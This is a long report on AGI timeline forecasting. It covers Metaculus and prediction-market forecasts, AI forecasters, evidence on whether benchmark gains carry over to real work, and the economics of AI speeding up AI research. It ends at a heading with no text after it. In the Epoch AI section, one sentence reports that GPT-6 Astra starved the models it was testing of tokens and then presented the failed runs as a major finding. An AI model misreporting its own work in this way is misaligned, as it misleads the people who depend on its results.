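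The AGI questions can stay open until 2199 or 2200, so forecasters may wait decades to be scored. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong records, gives two other reasons to put little weight on Metaculus's AI forecasts: the platform rewards shallow forecasts on a great many questions, and its aggregate includes forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. One of the group's founders guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus had done the equivalent of reading one long report on the risks of AI.

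### Two definitions of AGI

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. The easier one, now about "weakly general AI", began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. It requires "a single unified software system" that passes four tests. The system must:

- pass a Turing test, in which it converses well enough to seem human, at the level of a chatbot contest called the Loebner Prize;
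- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The question about the "first general AI system" has much stricter criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a market that copies those criteria, specifies a "2-hour, adversarial Turing test" with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to identify the machine. According to Longterm Wiki, the system also needs high scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and APPS, a set of programming problems. It must also have the robotic skill to assemble a model car.

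The robotics requirement and the tougher Turing test are good reasons to expect the second milestone to come years after the first. 80,000 Hours thinks the harder definition is both too strict and too lax. A system could do most remote office work but fail because it can't control a robot, or pass every test but still be unable to carry out a long project.

The easier question requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than that, so it could fail for a reason unrelated to its ability.

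### How the medians have moved

The table uses copies of two Metaculus pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). It also includes medians that Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), Epoch AI, The Decoder and 80,000 Hours recorded at the time.

| Date of forecast | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
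|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2051 | about 2070 |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| Early 2022 | – | mid-2057 |
| October 2022 | – | 2039 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Most of the fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The median for the harder question had already dropped by 18 years in 2022, and dropped another eight over the following year or so.

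Both medians have moved later since early 2025, which may be partly because time passed without AGI arriving. In February 2025, forecasters gave the harder milestone a 25% chance by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. Suppose 20% of their probability lay before June 2026. Once that date passed without AGI, 80% was left, and the new median would be the date by which they had originally given a 60% chance. That is about mid-2033, a little later than the median Metaculus showed in June 2026. So the forecasters needn't have seen any bad news about AI beyond the fact that AGI hadn't arrived.

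This doesn't explain the timing, though. The median moved 34 months in total, and 27 of those came between February and August 2025, which is too fast to be explained by the passage of time. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a wider change of mood, in which forecasts became much shorter after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, then lengthened again in the second half of 2025.

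New participants may also have moved the median. The harder question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and 1,741 in August. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* follows named individuals to avoid this problem, and finds that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their estimates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Metaculus's median for the harder question was still later in July 2026 than in August 2025.

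### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a forecasting group whose founders invited people with excellent records on forecasting platforms, and its members have discussed AI at length. In 2022, eleven members gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. They defined AGI as AI that transforms the world about as much as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would.

Eight members of the Samotsvety group forecast again in January 2023, using a new definition of AGI: a system that passes an adversarial Turing test against a human who is in the top 5% for knowledge and can consult experts. On average, they gave a 31% chance by 2030, 50% by 2041, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). This is a large increase from their earlier 32% by 2042, though the group described its earlier figures as "a bit lower". Some of the increase may come from the new definition. The members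 attributed it to their shift towards the inside view, more time to think and experience with the latest models.

The individual forecasts for 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%, and the median dates from 2034 to 2060. War was one source of uncertainty. The group thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without trouble between China and Taiwan.

Epoch AI's staff gave Samotsvety 40% of the weight in their average of judgement-based forecasts, compared with 23% for Metaculus and 8% for the AI Impacts survey. But the group's track record is mostly on geopolitics and technology within 12 months, and its members may share a bias because some came through effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. In 2022, the five who hadn't been heavily involved in the movement before joining gave AGI a 26% chance within 20 years, below the group's 32%, but a 77% chance by 2100, above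 the group's 73%. These differences are small, and five people are too few to show whether the group is biased.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the largest risks, including AI, after months of debate. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams from their own group, and finally joined mixed teams. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. If the two groups had disagreed because each knew things that the other didn't, their forecasts should have converged after they exchanged arguments.

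According to 80,000 Hours, the 33 superforecasters who answered a question about AGI gave a median 25% chance of it arriving by 2048. In a follow-up survey with more participants, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI only a 3.8% chance by 2070, and the median expert gave it 16%. The two superforecaster medians are compatible only if most superforecasters expected AGI to change the economy and society little, or if those who answered the second question were more sceptical. The first explanation would resemble the economists' view that even very capable AI would raise growth only modestly.

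The tournament took place before ChatGPT, and superforecasters have since forecast earlier dates. Those on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave answers that imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047.

### Prediction markets

Prediction markets use trading instead of a scoring rule. In the simplest kind, a "yes" contract pays one dollar if an event happens, and a "no" contract pays one dollar if it doesn't. If "yes" costs 30 cents, anyone who thinks the event is 50% likely can expect to profit by buying it, and their buying pushes the price up. The price therefore roughly reflects the probability that traders assign to the event. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, use real money, while Manifold uses play money.

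Manifold's copy of the harder Metaculus question showed an expected date of 2036 in April 2026, three years later than the Metaculus median that June. The two groups of forecasters may still agree, because Manifold's figure is an average, and a small chance of very late dates pulls an average later than a median. *Forecasting AGI* uses Manifold's predictions to draw a curve of the chance of AGI over time. The curve rises quickly until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, which makes sense if a long wait would mean that AGI is harder than people thought, or would give governments time to slow it down.

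### The cost of waiting

Suppose a contract pays one dollar in nine years if AGI has arrived by then. A trader who thinks this is 50% likely expects to receive 50 cents on average. But money saved at 4% interest grows by a factor of 1.04⁹ = 1.42 in nine years, so the contract is worth buying only below

0.50 / 1.42 = 35 cents

Someone who took that price as a probability would underestimate the trader's belief by 15 percentage points.

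The same trader also values a "no" contract at 35 cents. A "yes" and a "no" together cost about a dollar, so "no" gets that cheap only when "yes" rises to 65 cents. At any price in between, the trader does better by leaving the money in the bank:

| Trader's probability of AGI | Buys "yes" below | Buys "no" if "yes" costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 cents | 33 cents |
| 50% | 35 cents | 65 cents |
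| 90% | 63 cents | 93 cents |

Waiting can therefore distort the price in either direction. If a few enthusiasts push "yes" up to 30 cents, a sceptic who thinks the chance is 5% may still have no reason to bet against them. Traders can avoid the wait by selling early, but then they have to predict what other traders will believe.

Another distortion mostly lowers the price, because the winnings from "yes", as with bets against bonds, may be worth little in a world with AGI. If a trader expects a dollar to be worth half as much in that world, the most they will pay for "yes" falls from 35 cents to 18, while the value of "no" stays the same. A commenter on a forum post about *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but conceded that the offer wouldn't suit people who are certain of doom or utopia soon after AGI, a view the commenter considered extreme. But even someone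 who thinks such an outcome is only fairly likely should discount the winnings.

### Few traders and disputed wording

Markets on AGI can also be very small. Manifold's copy of the harder Metaculus question had about 23 traders, compared with roughly 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% with about seven traders. In a market that small, one person can move the price, and others gain little by correcting it.

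That market's resolution also depends on whether its creator feels "comfortable calling it AGI" when a system passes Metaculus's tests. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required that the achievement "is agreed upon by industry experts". It gave a 29% probability in March 2025. One commenter refused to bet because they considered industry experts biased. The objection looks reasonable, since Jensen Huang and Gary Marcus disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. Metaculus settles disputes over its easier question by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author. This guarantees an answer, but forecasters then have to predict how the panel would vote as well as how the technology will develop.

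### Possible remedies

An exchange can remove the cost of waiting by paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi has done. At 4% interest, the trader in the example would again pay up to 50 cents for either side. Interest doesn't compensate traders if their winnings lose their value after AGI.

Questions that resolve sooner avoid both problems. In 2026, for example, Metaculus asked what the highest score on one AI index would be at the end of August. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on such intermediate milestones. These tournaments would also build the record of resolved forecasts that the field lacks, but someone would still have to judge what a given score implies about AGI.

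Sarma and colleagues also want more conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a different investment policy. A market can pose such a question by cancelling all trades and refunding the money if the condition isn't met. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that few markets do, partly because refunds are a nuisance and partly because sports betting attracts more customers. The answers can also mislead. Suppose governments would agree to slow AI down only if it were advancing alarmingly fast. A market might then predict earlier AGI with an agreement than without one, even though the agreement itself would delay it.

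### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer such questions without traders, prizes or refunds. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model with software that takes it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, built by FutureSearch, whether Americans would get half as many respiratory infections by 2040. Within two minutes, it had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%, citing the number of cold viruses and how long trials take.

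AI forecasting systems improved quickly in 2026. Humans were still ahead in February, when Metaculus (2026) launched a benchmark for these systems and projected that AI would overtake the Metaculus community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark, ForecastBench. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

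Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that recent tournament results, like exhibition matches, don't prove that AI is the equal of human forecasters. It attributes the systems' success mainly to speed. In half an hour they can do research that would take a person a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, but they still make mistakes with probability and are sometimes too confident. Trading profits are weaker evidence because people hear about winning gambles far more often than losing ones. For example, one of Preseen's developers reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months.

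AI forecasters are attractive for AGI mainly because they can consider hundreds of narrow questions about chips, laws and research methods, and reconsider them every day. They don't need a payout, so a long wait doesn't distort their answers. Developers can also test an AI on old questions while hiding everything that happened afterwards, which nobody can do with a person. But this only works for questions that have resolved, and the Cup's questions resolved within months. About a year before the November 2026 article on Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. An AI asked for the date of AGI would also find the Metaculus medians within minutes, so its answer might largely repeat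 them.

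## Do benchmark trends predict real work?

Benchmark trends help forecast AGI only if they carry over to ordinary work, and forecasters disagree about whether they do. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade. Timothy B. Lee notes that real workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that what needs doing may be unclear, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the work is good.

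Forecasters who extend benchmark trends accept that performance on benchmarks and real work can differ. *AI 2027*, for example, warned that benchmark times and real-world times could differ considerably. But these forecasters argue that the same improvements in AI drive both, so performance on real work should follow the same exponential some time later.

Ramez Naam replies in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasters built these models before they had data on real work, and that the data now available contradict the models. Sceptics can also argue that developers train AI systems with reinforcement learning, which needs a clear signal of success. Programming and mathematics supply that signal, but choosing a research direction doesn't, so progress on checkable tasks may not transfer to it.

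### OpenAI's record of its own work

The best evidence on real work comes from inside AI companies. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents finished tasks that its researchers gave them, without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had described its method in an earlier report of the same name, published on 6 September. It took sessions from its researchers' everyday use of agents, grouped them by how long the work would probably have taken a person, and had an AI classifier judge whether each one succeeded. It excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, and its chart omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for November.

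If the November figures also exclude uncertain outcomes, they leave out much of the work that sceptics care about most, and even this record of real work would favour tasks with checkable results. The hours are also less reliable than METR's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out that they are based on estimates of human effort, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks.

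Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
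| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Because success rates vary this much between tasks, a change in the mix of tasks can change the average even if the models stay the same. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, for example, the average success rate would be 52%. If they then learned what agents are good at and shifted to 70% monitoring tasks, it would rise to 63%. OpenAI warned that such changes may explain part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But the September report found that researchers were delegating more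 high-level and longer tasks over time, which could bias the average the other way and hide some of the models' progress.

### From success rates to minutes

Naam used the data to estimate an 80% time horizon for real work. He puts it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He also estimated each company's 80% horizon on benchmarks from its model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. The results were 33 times the real-work figure at OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times at Google (roughly six hours). He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can complete by more than a hundredfold.

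It may seem odd that agents that complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours have a horizon of only 16 minutes. The reason is that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it also rises slowly as they get shorter. A rough calculation shows this. Treat the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints) and fit METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month:

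| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.00 | 0.66 | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Two points determine each curve exactly, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data, so these numbers are only illustrative. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he also made adjustments. But the calculation shows that the conclusion depends largely on the choice of success rate. At 50%, the horizon on real work grew almost as fast as the benchmark horizons, which double about every four months. At 80%, it barely grew, which agrees with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

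Success rates can be compared directly, without fitting a curve. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Unless the mix of tasks became easier, the length of task that agents could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

### How solid is the 33-fold gap?

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that agents use. He says the uncertainty in these adjustments doesn't change his overall conclusions much. However, the size of the gap is sensitive to them. If 10% of the tasks in every band were impossible, an agent that did 80% of the possible tasks would score 72%, which corresponds to 32 minutes on the October curve above. This correction alone would double the horizon from 16 minutes. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete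 every possible task to score 80%.

METR's tasks have less of this problem because people had completed most of them. A fair comparison would require knowing how often a human colleague, given only the same request, would also have failed.

The two sets of hours may also refer to different people, and METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the company's systems well, then part of the gap comes from whose hours are counted. Naam acknowledges a possible tenfold difference for this reason but replies that his gaps are larger. Dividing them by ten leaves much less striking gaps of 3.3 and 4.1.

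The benchmark side is also an estimate, which Naam inferred from ECI scores. An error of five points would double or halve the gap. He also says little about Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

There is still a gap. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on the more easily verified tasks in METR's original suite. But the gap could easily be ten times or less, rather than 33 times, if both measurements used the same person's hours and counted the same kinds of failure.

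### Work without an answer key

In its November update, METR tested models on some of the judgement that its older tasks left out. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

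The models are improving at this work, however. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A borderline acceptable design could presumably still not be worth using. Two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, a researcher who works with Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

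Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that human employees have to meet. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models.

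Hong and colleagues removed one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. This is evidence that automation of real work eventually follows progress on benchmarks. However, a test that drops every task AI has mastered will always show AI failing.

Automatic checks can also overstate quality. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, for poor quality or broken conventions.

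Poor judgement could hold AI back on long projects even if it became perfect at everything a computer can check. Suppose a project needs one judgement call every two hours, and a model gets 90% of them right but can't detect its own mistakes. It would have a 50% chance of working for 13 hours without a bad call, and an 80% chance of working for four. Getting better at programming wouldn't lengthen either time, but halving the rate of bad calls would roughly double both. If judgement is improving steadily, AI's performance on real work will keep improving at the same pace, though a missing ability could still stall it.

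### Trials with human developers

METR's trials of developers were a more direct test of whether AI helps people do real work faster. In 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work, reports that AI slowed the developers down by 19%. They had expected AI to speed them up, and after the trial they still believed that it had.

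Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models at the time, had a benchmark horizon of about an hour. The trial therefore showed that a model could complete half of the benchmark programming tasks that take people about an hour and still slow experts down when they worked on their own code. It also gave good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. But 16 developers are a small sample, and people who know a project less well might have gained more.

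METR's follow-up study, published in February 2026, found an uplift of 1.2 for developers who had also taken part in the first trial and 1.04 for new recruits. The uncertainty range for each estimate included the possibility of no speedup.

By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. This lowers the estimate. Suppose AI halves the time for 50 of a developer's 100 hours of work and makes no difference to the rest. The total falls to 75 hours, an uplift of 1.33. If the developer withholds half of the work that AI speeds up, the work in the trial falls from 75 hours to 62.5, an uplift of only 1.2. Randomly assigning the remaining tasks can't correct this, because the withheld ones never enter the trial.

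The trials measured people working with AI, so their results don't convert into a horizon for AI working alone. An agent that usually fails can still save time. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, and a person needs 20 minutes to check the result and redoes the whole task if the agent failed. The expected time is 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under two hours, which is an uplift of 1.5. If checking takes more than 83 minutes, using the agent wastes time. Infobae reports that in an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Time savings like these may explain that preference, even though agents still fail at most of the longer tasks.

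### A constant gap or a growing one

If real work stays a fixed factor behind the benchmarks, the delay is the time benchmark results take to grow by that factor. Naam's 33-fold gap is five doublings, which puts real work 20 months behind at four months per doubling. His 41-fold gap for Google adds less than two months. Even a hundredfold gap means a delay of only 27 months. With the older doubling time of seven months, the 33-fold gap would mean a delay of almost three years.

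A growing gap has a much larger effect, because real work then follows a slower trend. The table starts in October 2026 and projects when AI will do tasks of one work month (167 hours) at 80% reliability. It uses Naam's 16 minutes for real work and his implied nine hours for benchmarks.

| | Doubling time | One-month tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 4 months | March 2028 |
| Real work, constant gap | 4 months | November 2029 |
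| Real work, growing gap | 8 months | December 2032 |
| Real work, at the rough 80% pace since March | 19 months | 2041 |

If the doubling time for real work is eight months, the gap also doubles every eight months and would reach about 260-fold after two years. Forecasters would soon learn very little about real work from the benchmarks.

A constant gap might not delay a forecast if the forecaster has already allowed for it. Daniel Kokotajlo thought in April that an Automated Coder would need a benchmark horizon of a year, or about 2,000 hours. With a 33-fold gap, that corresponds to 61 hours of real work. If he chose a long horizon because he expected benchmarks to overstate AI's abilities, delaying his forecast by another 20 months would count the gap twice.

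So far, the evidence for a large gap between benchmarks and real work is much stronger than the evidence that the gap is growing. Google's data cover a single period, so they can't show a trend. OpenAI's cover less than a year, during which researchers changed what they delegated and OpenAI changed its method. The slow growth at 80% is what we would expect if Naam is right, but it could also appear if researchers began giving agents more short requests that were vague or unusually hard. The faster growth at 50% is harder to reconcile with progress on real work being several times slower than progress on benchmarks.

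### Measurements that would decide

OpenAI could settle much of this by saving a sample of real requests from one month, with the files and tools the agents had, and giving the same sample to every new model. Changes in delegation would no longer affect the trend. Asking human colleagues to attempt some of the requests would show how many are impossible and how long the others really take. METR's contractors could attempt them too, which would put the benchmark and the real work on the same scale.

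To test judgement, METR could have the same researchers score a mix of human and AI evaluation designs every few months, without knowing which are which. Developer trials could assign AI to people or teams for weeks at a time, before anyone chooses the tasks. This would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, though some might still refuse to join.

The two views also lead to different predictions for June 2027, eight months after the October data. If the gap is constant and benchmarks keep doubling every four months, OpenAI's 80% horizon on a frozen sample should rise from 16 minutes to about an hour. If real work doubles every eight months, the horizon should reach 32 minutes. At the rough pace since March, it would reach only about 21 minutes.

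## Will AI research done by AI speed up progress?

The projections for June 2027 all assume that progress continues at a steady rate. But AI systems now do part of the work of designing and testing better AI systems. If this speeds up progress, forecasts that assume a constant rate will give dates that are too late. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would certainly set off an "intelligence explosion". Economists have since worked out the conditions under which this feedback would accelerate and those under which it would fade.

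### When the loop accelerates

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard model of innovation. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a model of a given ability. Let *R* be total research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β

where *c* is a constant, λ is how much extra effort helps, and β is how quickly discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. Usually *R* grows only because companies hire people and buy chips. But if better algorithms produce AI that helps with research, *R* also grows with *A*. Suppose the number of people and chips stays fixed, and *R* rises in proportion to *A*^*k*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ*k* − β), so progress accelerates if

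(λ/β) × *k* > 1

The ratio λ/β is called the return to research, and *k* measures how strongly better algorithms feed back into research effort. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if λ and β are both 1 and the first doubling takes six months:

| *k* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI gives no help) | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
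| 0.5 | 6 months | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

At *k* = 0.5, AI helps a great deal, but progress still slows because ideas get harder to find faster than AI's help grows. Good's conclusion therefore doesn't necessarily follow, even if AI does all the research. At *k* = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months, so *k* would have to fall eventually.

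Davidson's 2023 model added this loop to Cotra's. In the model, AI gradually takes over tasks in research and the wider economy. Davidson measured the speed of this "takeoff" by the time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, and his median estimate was about three years.

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the loop already sustains itself. They estimated the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive.

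Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave engineers little or no clear uplift. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, or about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the return per point has been rising. By October, staff reported a twelvefold uplift from Anthropic's best internal model. If that model scored less than about seven points higher than the one they used in April, the latest gains would be above the threshold, provided the staff's reports were accurate.

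### From one worker to the whole company

A twelvefold uplift for researchers doesn't make AI progress twelve times as fast. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, and that AI research doesn't make the supply of chips grow much faster in the short run. If compute and algorithms each contribute half of normal progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double overall progress.

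Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that pace then takes a ninefold uplift. The table applies the same reasoning to other uplifts, and the last column shows what happens if experimental compute matters twice as much as labour:

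| Uplift of researchers | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall progress | Overall, if compute matters twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

These effects fade unless the uplift keeps growing, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that researchers at a company whose progress has doubled now need an uplift of about tenfold. She compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes for everyone else, which is worth much more than having ten times as many staff.

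### The compute bottleneck

The square-root formula assumes that labour can partly replace experiments. If it can't, AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. An attempt to measure how well labour can replace that compute, using changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive.

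Some algorithmic improvements also help only in larger training runs. AI might discover many of these quickly, but a company would still have to wait for the chips to use them. But better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate, slower loop that could sustain acceleration even if the research loop alone couldn't.

AI may also speed up only some parts of AI research. The other parts would limit the overall gain, just as the tasks people still do would limit the gain from automating an economy. For example, perfecting a process that uses half of the training compute can at most double efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI also started to improve the other parts. AI is most likely to help where results are easy to check, such as making trained models run faster, and less likely to help with designing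 new kinds of neural network.

Such a loop could also run on narrow abilities. AI might become superb at optimising algorithms while improving much more slowly at management or law. An AI company's benchmark scores would then improve at an accelerating rate long before it built a system that met a broad definition of AGI.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge the strength of the loop mainly from what companies chose to publish. That month, METR released an assessment based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people studied internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay it.

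METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main public evidence is growth on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI growth since October 2025, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
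| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and it wasn't confident in this finding.

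The result surprised many forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its August risk report, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, Benzinga (2026) reported. METR thinks the risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

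### Other explanations

Part of the measured speed-up may come from unusually slow growth at Anthropic from 2023 to 2025, a possibility METR acknowledges. If the true earlier rate was 36% higher than measured, the speed-up ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4, which is also the ratio for all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR for why the ratio for all developers is lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the second is right, the ratio for Anthropic alone could be the better guide to real progress.

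Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* mentions hiring as another possible cause. More researchers would raise *R* in the equation whether or not AI helped them. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the late 2025 acceleration, and that AI's share has grown since.

ECI scores had also accelerated after April 2024, by almost as much as they did later. AI can't have caused much of that earlier acceleration by speeding up research, since it was still slowing experienced developers down in METR's 2025 trial. Other causes, such as the new methods of training models to reason, could have nearly doubled the pace again in the later acceleration, although by 2026 AI was doing far more of the research.

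AECI also covers mainly tasks that are easy to check, so the 1.9 may measure the narrow kind of acceleration. METR says little about whether harder-to-judge work has sped up as much. But METR may also have underestimated the change, because some growth rates had risen further by the end of its assessment and AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

### How much one redacted study can support

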